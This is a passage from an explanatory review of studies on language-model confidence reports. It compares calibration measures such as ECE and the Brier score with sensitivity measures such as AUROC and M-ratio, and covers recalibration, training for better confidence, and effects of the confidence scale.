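| B | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| B, relabelled | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100% right, 99% wrong | 0.8 | 0.198 | 1 | 0.196 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.196 |
| Reports of 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Reports of 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

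B has a better Brier score than A even though it is worse calibrated and makes twice as many mistakes. For this reason, *Probability calibration*, a guide for users of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that a lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

The Servajeans' case has a poor Brier score, 0.196, even though its confidence reports rank every correct answer above every wrong one. A model with the same accuracy that reported 80% for every answer would have a better score, 0.16. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. The reports of 100% and 99% fail this test, so someone who takes them literally is worse off than someone who assumes 80% for every answer.

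Resolution is similar to sensitivity but ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier whose predictions are always the exact opposite of the truth has the highest possible resolution. Its AUROC would be 0. Resolution measures how informative the reports would be after the best possible relabelling, which might include reversing the scale.

### Which decisions need accurate values

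Someone who checks just the least confident tenth of a model's answers needs its confidence reports only to rank wrong answers below right ones. Reports of 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one would do this perfectly.

To measure how much ranking answers by confidence helps, Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest token confidence. This raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base version of Llama-3 and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2. His four models ranked the same by accuracy gain as by normalized information, his measure of how informative confidence is. Gemma-2's confidence was the least informative of the four, but its retained answers were still more accurate than Llama-3's because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

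A rule such as "act only if the answer is at least 95% likely to be right" needs accurate confidence values. In the Servajeans' case, this rule would accept every wrong answer. With model A, it would correctly reject every answer, since each has only a 90% chance of being right.

A confidence threshold chosen on one test may also fail on another. Shen chose thresholds on the science exam that should have kept mistakes below 20% of the accepted answers, then used them on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on each test reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. But Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over the limit, because its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

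When a perfectly calibrated model accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the least certain of them have a 95% chance of being right, so the accuracy of the whole group is usually higher than 95%. In Shen's example, Qwen2.5-14B accepted answers with a recalibrated confidence of at least 0.702, and about 86% of them were right.

The confidence values themselves also matter when people have to choose between their own answer and a model's. In Li and Steyvers' theory, a person should switch to the model's answer when it is more likely to be right than their own. Someone who is 70% sure of their answer needs to know whether the model's answer is more than 70% likely to be right, and they can't work that out from how it ranks in confidence among the model's other answers.

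### Whether sensitivity matters more

If a system relies on confidence, Cacioli recommends choosing a model with more informative confidence over one with lower ECE. The main argument is that calibration is easier to fix. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) gives this argument a mathematical basis by showing that isotonic regression can recover the true probabilities if the scores already rank cases as well as possible.

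This is good advice for someone who has a set of marked answers from the same model on the same kind of question. A company that processes thousands of invoices can mark a few hundred and use them to fit a map. Ma and colleagues found that as few as 50 marked answers could reduce ECE substantially. Proving that a threshold is safe takes more marked answers. Shen used his 200 marked questions to look for thresholds that would keep mistakes below 10% with 95% certainty. He couldn't certify one for any model, even though Qwen2.5-14B made mistakes on only about 8% of the remaining science questions.

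The advice works less well for a person who asks a chatbot one question. That person has no marked answers to recalibrate with and no other reports to rank this one against, so they can only go by its value. *Risk prediction for individual patients* similarly argues that doctors who use a predicted risk to advise a patient should make sure the prediction tool is well calibrated. It adds that AUROC depends strongly on how risks are distributed. The calibrated model with reports of 0.9 and 0.7 has an AUROC of only 0.656, but a user who is told "70%" can take that as the probability that the answer is correct.

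Li and Steyvers show that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if it has higher sensitivity, but their result depends on people knowing what the confidence reports mean. For example, suppose a person is right 70% of the time and can get advice from one of two AIs. The first has an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.60, and the second has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.85. By their formula, the person would be right 80.2% of the time with the first and 83.4% with the second.

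In one experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a noisy animation, with advice from an AI. They made better decisions when the AI had higher metacognitive sensitivity.

But the formula assumes that the person knows how accurate the AI is at each confidence level. If both AIs reported at least 90% for every answer and the person took those reports literally, the person would always follow the AI's advice. They would then be right 80% of the time with the first AI and 75% with the second, so the less sensitive AI would be the better adviser.

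## What studies that measured both have found

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, worsened the calibration of the probabilities the model gave to answer options. Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that the confidence models stated was too high, across different companies' models and different prompts. However, Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, cite a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues that chat models' stated confidence can be better calibrated than their token probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe overconfidence as general in smaller models but mostly limited to hard tasks in larger ones, and they list post-training on human feedback among its causes. Researchers have since had some success using further training to improve the stated numbers.

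### Training a model to report better numbers

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, measured both ECE and AUROC before and after such training. They used GPT-4.1-mini, from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-70B, from Meta, and asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. To train the models, they needed examples of good confidence reports, which they made in three steps:

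1. Ask the model the same question ten times and find its most common answer.
2. Count how many of the ten replies gave that answer.
3. Look up how often answers with that count were right, add a little random noise, and use the result as the confidence the model should report.

For example, on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question, a model might be right only 35% of the time when it gives the same answer eight times out of ten. It would then learn to report a confidence of about 0.35 in such cases.

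The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and the trivia test TriviaQA. Steyvers and colleagues then tested the models on new questions from these sets and on three sets not used in training: TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning).

| Test | Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
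| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
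| MetaMedQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| LegalBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| LegalBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

AUROC rose in all 12 cases and ECE fell in 10, though four of the AUROC increases were too small to be statistically significant. Accuracy never changed by more than 5 percentage points, so the higher AUROCs probably don't come from better performance on the questions.

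The ECEs before training are higher than they would be on an ordinary test. For MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, Steyvers and colleagues left out many of the questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, which were mostly the easier ones. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 46% of all GSM8K questions but only 23% of those in the test. Since the model was already overconfident, choosing harder questions widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

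On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse for both models even though AUROC rose. This is probably because the models learned to report lower confidence from questions they often got wrong, and that confidence was too low for TruthfulQA, where they answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Ma and colleagues saw the same thing when they fitted a recalibration map on hard maths problems and applied it to easy ones. Steyvers and colleagues don't mark either increase in ECE as statistically significant, but an increase of 0.10 is hard to attribute to chance because accuracy on the test's 790 questions has a standard error of only about 0.014.

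Even before training, ECE was a poor guide to sensitivity. Llama's ECE was 0.27 on both TriviaQA and MetaMedQA, but its AUROC was 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on MetaMedQA. Its stated confidence would have helped a user find mistakes in the trivia answers but would have been almost useless for the medical ones.

Calibration and sensitivity diverged more when a model was trained on only one set of questions. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on trivia, its ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.61 to 0.20, but its AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. After it was trained only on maths, its ECE on trivia fell from 0.41 to 0.10, while its AUROC went from 0.75 to 0.71, a drop that could be due to chance. A model that had only learned to report lower confidence would produce similar results.

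The AUROC formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, but the software probably gave them the usual half credit. The models mostly reported 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95 before training and used more varied values afterwards, so if ties had scored 0, AUROC would have risen just because there were fewer of them. But with so many ties before training, that rule would probably have pushed some of the pre-training AUROCs well below 0.5, and none is below 0.51.

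### Whether the training carries over to another task

Steyvers and colleagues also showed the models two questions at a time and asked which one they were more confident of answering correctly. The models don't report a numerical confidence in this task, so it measures sensitivity without involving calibration. Among pairs where the model got one question right and the other wrong, the score is the share in which it picked the one it got right. Like AUROC, the score is 0.5 for random choices.

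Training on one task did little to improve the other. Training GPT-4.1-mini on reporting numbers significantly improved its comparison score on only one of six tests, MetaMedQA, from 0.66 to 0.74. Training it on comparisons significantly improved the AUROC of its stated numbers only on MMLU-Pro, from 0.52 to 0.60. Its ECE on LegalBench also fell, from 0.33 to 0.27, but its accuracy there rose by 8 points, which could explain the whole drop in ECE if the model was overconfident.

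Training on both tasks together raised GPT-4.1-mini's combined AUROC across the three unfamiliar tests to 0.76, compared with 0.73 for training on numbers alone. For Llama, the figures were 0.74 and 0.70. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama's ECE still rose from 0.08 to 0.18.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two tasks as separate routines instead of drawing on a single sense of uncertainty. The GSM8K results suggest another possibility. Before any training, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.75 when comparing two maths problems, but the AUROC of its stated numbers was only 0.53. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the pairs contained only questions that differed in consistency.) Training on numbers raised the AUROC to 0.77, but the model may already have had the information and only learned to express it as a number, which wouldn't help it compare questions. That can't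 explain the results on MMLU-Pro, where the comparison score started at only 0.55 and training on numbers still raised AUROC to 0.67.

### Underconfident models

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports ECE, AUROC and the Brier score for the same answers. Nazzal wrote a program to generate 45 fictional patient descriptions and asked gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, whether each patient more likely had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The descriptions varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether some of it was missing or contradictory. The model saw each description with three versions of the prompt, making 135 trials, of which 108 had a correct answer.

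On those 108 trials, the model was right 93.5% of the time and reported an average confidence of 78.4%. Its ECE was 0.151, the same as the gap between its accuracy and average confidence, so all of the measured calibration error was underconfidence. Its AUROC was 0.876, which means it usually reported higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong.

The Brier score was 0.077. Reporting 93.5% for every answer would have scored better, at 0.061, despite an AUROC of 0.5. As with the model that reported 100% when right and 99% when wrong, poor calibration would harm someone who took the numbers literally more than sensitivity would help them.

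The model was also overconfident in one group of cases, which the overall ECE does not show. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs of depression, the model got 4 of 9 answers right, with an average confidence of 72.8%. In the matching cases where the evidence favoured depression, it got all nine right, with an average confidence of 75.6%. In bins that contain both kinds of case, the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information had almost no effect.

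The AUROC of 0.876 depends on only seven wrong answers, all from the two hardest kinds of Alzheimer's case. Each wrong answer is in a seventh of the pairs of right and wrong answers that the AUROC compares, so a different confidence report on just one of them could change it by up to 0.14. Nazzal also calculated an M-ratio of 0.31, from a d′ of 3.46 and a meta-d′ of 1.07, but he calls it exploratory. The meta-d′ fits poorly with the observed AUROC, because an unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would have an AUROC of only 0.66. The d′ is also uncertain, because the model never mistook depression for Alzheimer's, which would make d′ infinite without the correction that Nazzal applied.

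He ran the same test on four other OpenAI models. The number of mistakes follows from each model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes in 108 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.713 | 31 | 0.644 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.963 | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5 | 0.944 | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 1.000 | 0 | undefined |

Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models don't necessarily have better sensitivity. That may be true, but the difference between gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5 is weak evidence for it, because they made only four and six mistakes. Only gpt-5-nano made enough mistakes for a reasonably stable estimate.

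The most capable model in the comparison, gpt-5.5, made no mistakes, so there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Its mean confidence was 78.6%. Nazzal doesn't give its ECE, but when every answer is right, no bin can be overconfident, so ECE equals 1 minus mean confidence. If that mean covers the same 108 trials, the ECE is 0.214. By this measure, gpt-5.5 is worse calibrated than gpt-4.1-nano because it is more accurate but no more confident. Testing both properties in frontier models will require questions hard enough that the models get a fair number wrong.

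Frontier models can also combine good sensitivity with overconfidence. Liu and colleagues describe work by Cash and colleagues in which proprietary models separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did on some tasks, such as predicting American football results, but were still largely overconfident. They warn that such experiments often use fewer than 50 questions.

### Whether accurate models are more sensitive

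In theory, AUROC should rise with skill at the task, and it does across a wide range of models. Li and Steyvers calculated AUROC from the token probabilities of 102 versions of open models and found that it correlated at 0.84 with accuracy on a reading-comprehension test.

Cacioli found no such pattern in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which compares four models of similar size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another factual test, at seven temperature settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. He reports no ECE, so his results can't show whether calibration and sensitivity moved together. They do show how sensitivity, measured with token confidence, varied with accuracy. These are his results at a temperature of 1, with corrected marks:

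| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Normalized information, TriviaQA | Normalized information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

Cacioli first reported that the four models' ranking by accuracy on TriviaQA was the exact reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was, but he withdrew this finding after correcting his marks. Mistral had ranked last for accuracy and first for informative confidence, but with the corrected marks it ranked third for both. The rank correlation between accuracy and normalized information is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time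 in six.

The marking error also affected AUROC. Mistral's fell from 0.855 to 0.792 after the correction, which means the right answers that the old scorer had rejected tended to have low token confidence. The original figure overstated how well Mistral's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because it counted low confidence in these wrongly rejected answers as successful error detection.

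In Cacioli's figures for Natural Questions, Mistral scored 0.085 and Gemma-2 scored 0.108, which contradicts his claim that Gemma-2's confidence was the least informative on both tests.

On TriviaQA, normalized information varied at least as much with the subject of the question as with the model. It was lowest in science and technology for all four models, and highest in pop culture for three of them. Gemma-2's score varied by a factor of 3.5 across subjects, from 0.079 to 0.275, while the four models' overall scores differed by a factor of 2. A single AUROC for a general test may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers in a particular subject, such as chemistry.

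Cacioli also compared how much token confidence varied among wrong answers and among right ones. The ratio of wrong-answer spread to right-answer spread was 0.78 in Mistral, so confidence varied more among right answers. In the base version of Llama-3 the ratio was 1.18, so confidence varied more among wrong answers. The order of the models by this ratio was the same on Natural Questions. Two models with the same AUROC can therefore have different optimal confidence thresholds.

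### Temperature and answering only the confident half

Cacioli varied the sampling temperature, which is unrelated to temperature scaling. A higher sampling temperature makes a model choose less probable tokens more often. Accuracy fell for all four models as he raised it, but normalized information changed by at most 0.027 for three of them between 0.3 and 1.0. Lowering the temperature would make these three models more accurate with little change in how informative their confidence is.

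The base version of Llama-3 was the exception. Its normalized information changed by 0.103, and its confidence became more informative as accuracy fell. This may be because a higher temperature makes the model write more low-probability tokens. Answers containing these tokens are more often wrong, and token confidence directly reflects their low probabilities. Stated confidence might not change in the same way, so this result may not apply to confidence reports.

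When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each model's answers, accuracy rose by 26.3 points for the base version of Llama-3, 24.4 for the instruct version and 17.4 for Gemma-2. The models ranked in the same order on normalized information.

Accuracy limits how much a model can gain, although he argues that differences in accuracy matter less here because he measured each gain within one model. The base version of Llama-3 started at 47.8%. If all its right answers had been in the confident half, accuracy there would have been 95.6%, a gain of 47.8 points. Gemma-2 started at 62.7% and could gain at most 37.3 points. As a share of the largest possible gain, the results are 55% for the base version of Llama-3, 59% for the instruct version and 47% for Gemma-2. Gemma-2 is still the lowest of these three, but the instruct version of Llama-3 now ranks above the base version.

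### How an adviser's sensitivity affects people's decisions

In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and chose which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 trials, they learned which colour was correct.

Each participant worked with one of five simulated assistants. The last column shows what Li and Steyvers' formula predicts for people who use the advice perfectly, assuming for simplicity that they are equally sure of all their own answers.

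| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When the assistant's AUROC was 0.50, people ended up about as accurate as the assistant. When its AUROC was 0.99 and its accuracy was the same, people ended up 12 points more accurate than the assistant and 25 points more accurate than they had been alone. They knew when to follow its advice and when to keep their own answer.

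The least accurate assistant, which was right 55% of the time, was one of the most useful. Participants were about as accurate on their own, but reached 78% accuracy when they worked with it. They did significantly better than those whose assistant was 66% accurate and had an AUROC of 0.50, 0.76 or 0.89.

These results are good evidence that sensitivity can matter more than accuracy, but the conditions were favourable. An AUROC of 0.99 is higher than any of the language models described here achieved. Over a more realistic range, raising the assistant's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89 improved people's final accuracy by 4 points. The participants also got feedback after every trial, so they could learn what a confidence of 80 meant. People who ask a chatbot for legal advice rarely find out so quickly whether it was right. Li and Steyvers varied accuracy and sensitivity but not calibration, so the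 experiment can't show how much poor calibration would hurt people who get no feedback.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

Moran and Whiting argue that a model may get a high AUROC because its confidence reflects which questions are hard for language models in general, rather than which answers that particular model is likely to get wrong.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. A model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 50% of the hard ones, and it reports 0.9 confidence for every easy question and 0.5 for every hard one. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.74, so it does well on both measures. But its reports don't distinguish the hard questions it got right from the ones it got wrong, and any other model that could recognize a hard question could have produced the same reports.

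Moran and Whiting looked for knowledge specific to each model by testing 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of questions. In their main test, before a model tried a question, they asked it whether it could answer, yes or no. They didn't calculate ECE.

The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. On a general-knowledge test, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence. The models differed mainly in how readily they said yes. The results on maths and coding questions were more complicated, and Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory because the data didn't fit the assumptions of their method.

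Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If confidence reports reflect each model's own strengths, a model whose report is "yes" should do better on that question than one whose report is "no". They measured this with a correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, which averaged 0.037 on the general-knowledge test and 0.025 on a set of olympiad maths problems. Even these small correlations disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy.

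Another set of maths problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072 that remained when accuracy was similar. Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models, which are specially trained to work through problems step by step, often solved the problem before saying whether they could. The correlation was strongest when they compared a reasoning model with one without this training, and was not significant when both models were of the same kind.

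In a further test, the researchers asked one model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. They then compared how well this and the average confidence of all the models predicted that one model's mistakes. The group average had the higher AUROC in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on the general-knowledge test, the group average's AUROC was 0.750, against 0.622 for the model's own confidence. For GPT-4o on the same test, the difference was much smaller, 0.751 against 0.731.

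This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. An average over many models is less noisy than one model's judgment, so it can predict better even if the single model has information about itself that the others lack. A better test would add the model's own confidence to the group average and check whether the prediction improves. The comparison of pairs avoids this problem and is the stronger part of the argument.

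The objection also applies less directly to confidence in an answer the model has already given. Moran and Whiting define the ability they are looking for as one that doesn't require attempting the task, so they don't count confidence that comes from solving the problem. But a person deciding whether to trust an answer has no reason to exclude such confidence. Steyvers and colleagues, Nazzal and Cacioli all measured confidence in a particular answer, which may contain clues that the question doesn't.

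Nazzal found a little evidence of this. After he adjusted for the strength and quality of the evidence in each case, gpt-4.1-nano was still about 5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. This suggests its confidence reflected more than difficulty, but he measured difficulty using weights he had assigned himself, and the result depends on the same seven mistakes. Moran and Whiting also cite Binder and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could.

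Researchers could test the objection by using one model's confidence to predict another model's mistakes on the same questions. If the AUROC is as high as it is for the first model's own mistakes, the confidence is probably tracking the difficulty of the questions. Cacioli gave the same questions to all four of his models and published the results, so anyone could run this test on his data.

The objection matters for some uses more than others. A company that sends a model's least confident answers to a human checker will catch mistakes even if the model's confidence reflects only how hard the question is. But if the company asks two models and accepts the more confident answer, each model's confidence needs to reflect that model's own chance of being right. If confidence reflects only the question's difficulty, the more confident model may just be the one that gives higher numbers in general.

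## How calibration error moved when the confidence scale changed

Most studies of confidence reports use a single scale, usually 0 to 100 or 0 to 1. Dai and Wang asked models the same questions on 13 different scales. When they replaced the 0–100 scale with a 60–100 scale, ECE rose and M-ratio fell for all six models.

### The experiment

The six models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, LLaMA-4-Maverick, the smaller LLaMA-4-Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, the 1,319 maths problems in the GSM8K test set, and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The sampling temperature was 0, so each model always chose its most probable next token.

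The scales fall into three groups, with 0–100 as the baseline for all of them:

- **Coarser scales:** 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50.
- **Narrowed scales:** 20–100, 40–100 and 60–100.
- **Irregular ranges:** 0–73, 14–86, 7–79, 3–38 and 0–97.

Only the two end points in the confidence instruction changed between scales. Their labels stayed the same, so on the narrowest scale the prompt included "60 means no confidence at all and 100 means absolute certainty". This label gives 60 the meaning that 0 has on the usual scale, since a model might otherwise reasonably take 60 to mean a 60% chance of being right. On GSM8K, the model also wrote out its working before giving its answer and confidence.

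Dai and Wang normalized the reports and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins. For meta-d′, they counted a report as high-confidence if its normalized value was above a threshold, and they used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. On the 60–100 scale, these thresholds are 96 and 98. The figures below are averages over the three tests.

### Narrowed scales

| Model | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 60–100 | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 20–100 | M-ratio, 40–100 | M-ratio, 60–100 |
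|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

When the confidence scale changed from 0–100 to 60–100, the average ECE rose from about 0.13 to 0.20 and the average M-ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.58. These changes are large compared with the differences between models. GPT-5.2 has the best score in every column, but its scores on the 60–100 scale are worse than Gemini's on the 0–100 scale. Someone who compared two published studies without noticing that they used different scales could easily pick the wrong model.

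Raising the lower bound of the confidence scale to 20 barely changed M-ratio, which fell by 0.02 for five models and rose by 0.02 for Gemini. None of these changes was statistically significant. On the 40–100 scale, M-ratio fell by 0.07 to 0.11, significantly for every model except Gemini. On the 60–100 scale, it fell by 0.16 to 0.23, significantly for all six. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ itself fell from 1.84 to 1.38, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval for the difference 0.38 to 0.55).

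Dai and Wang don't report ECE for the 20–100 or 40–100 scales, so we can't trace it across the scales as we can M-ratio. ECE may also have stayed about level at first and then risen, but the two values available for each model are consistent with other patterns too.

The models whose ECE rose most also lost the most M-ratio. For both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, ECE rose by 0.08 and M-ratio fell by 0.23. For Maverick and Qwen3-30B the changes were 0.07 and 0.19, for Scout 0.06 and 0.17, and for Gemini 0.04 and 0.16. The two orderings match exactly, which would happen by chance once in 180 times if the changes were unrelated. But the match depends on measuring absolute rather than relative changes. Qwen3-30B lost the largest share of its original M-ratio, 31%, but its ECE rose by 41%, the second smallest relative increase.

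The rise in ECE is more worrying because M-ratio also fell. A change of scale could raise ECE just by attaching different numbers to the same judgments, and recalibration could undo that. But unless the fixed thresholds explain the fall in M-ratio, it suggests that the reports also lost information, which can't be recovered by recalibrating. AUROC doesn't use a fixed threshold, so it would be a useful check, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

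### Coarser scales

On the coarser scales, ECE and M-ratio improved or worsened by smaller amounts. Each cell of this table gives ECE first and then M-ratio.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 / 0.84 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.08 / 0.91 | 0.08 / 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.73 | 0.11 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.74 |
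| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.12 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.89 | 0.11 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.14 / 0.71 | 0.12 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.83 | 0.12 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.80 | 0.13 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.19 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.61 | 0.15 / 0.68 | 0.17 / 0.63 | 0.17 / 0.62 |

Every model had its lowest ECE and highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, and M-ratio was highest there in all 18 combinations of model and test. The 0–5 scale was the worst of the five on both measures, with an ECE 0.01 or 0.02 above the 0–100 value. Each model's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the five scales, so the differences in ECE and M-ratio don't simply reflect changes in accuracy.

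Changing the confidence scale from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered ECE by 0.02 to 0.04 and raised M-ratio by 0.03 to 0.07. Narrowing the scale to 60–100 had larger effects in the opposite direction. On average, it raised ECE by more than twice as much and lowered M-ratio by more than three times as much. A developer therefore has more to lose from choosing a bad scale than to gain from replacing 0–100 with the best one.

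The two measures mostly improved or worsened together here too. On the 0–10 scale, GPT-5.2 and Gemini had a better (lower) ECE than on 0–100 but a worse (lower) M-ratio, though these differences were only 0.01 or 0.02. However, the sizes of the changes did not match across models as they did on the 60–100 scale. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gain in M-ratio from the 0–20 scale, but the two Qwen models had the smallest falls in ECE.

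Dai and Wang used MMLU to check whether the advantage of the 0–20 scale depended on the temperature or the prompt. At temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1, the scale raised M-ratio by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.07 for Maverick. GPT-5.2 also gained 0.03 when the prompt told it to act as a calibrated forecaster, and again when the labels were reversed so that the lower bound meant certainty. They ran these checks only on 0–20 and 0–100, so we don't know whether the 60–100 result depends on the temperature or the prompt.

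### Irregular ranges

On the 0–73 scale, M-ratio was 0.06 to 0.09 lower than on 0–100, and between 1.8% and 5.8% of reports were clearly outside the range. The 14–86 and 7–79 scales gave almost the same results. The effects were much larger on the 3–38 scale, where M-ratio fell by 0.18 to 0.24 and the share of out-of-range reports ran from 8.6% for GPT-5.2 to 21.2% for Qwen3-30B. Dai and Wang counted a report as out of range only if it missed by more than 5% of the scale's width, so on this scale 39 would not have counted but 40 would.

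These results help rule out too few values as the explanation for what happened on the 60–100 scale. That scale has 41 values, while 3–38 has 36 and 0–20, which produced the best scores, has only 21.

### Round numbers and the ceiling

Dai and Wang attribute the results to the models' preference for round numbers. In their view, a model picks a confidence number much as it picks any other token, rather than forming a continuous estimate and finding the matching point on the scale. Most reports therefore land on familiar numbers such as 90, 95 and 100. A 0–20 scale has fewer competing round numbers but still has enough steps to express different degrees of doubt. On a 60–100 scale, the reports cluster near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

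Crowding reports near the top of the scale could affect both ECE and sensitivity. Suppose a model reports 80 for its doubtful answers and 95 for the others on the usual scale, but 98 and 99 for the same answers on the 60–100 scale. The normalized confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.95 for the doubtful answers and from 0.95 to 0.975 for the others, so an overconfident model has a higher ECE. If the model instead reports 99 for both groups, its reports no longer separate them, and its sensitivity falls too.

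Dai and Wang measured crowding by dividing the width of the band that contains the middle 90% of a model's reports by the width of the scale. For GPT-5.2, the band covered 12.4% of the 0–100 scale and 7.2% of the 60–100 scale. Since the second scale is 40 points wide, the band shrank from about 12 points to about 3. For Qwen3-30B, it shrank from about 8 points to just over 1.

These figures support the crowding part of the explanation, but they fit less well with the idea that models choose numbers out of habit. A model that ignored the new lower bound and kept writing the same numbers would have kept its 12-point band, which is 31% of the narrower scale. Its 95s would have become 0.875 after normalization, making an overconfident model look less overconfident. So the models did respond to the new scale by giving reports that were closer together, and a preference for familiar numbers doesn't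 by itself explain why.

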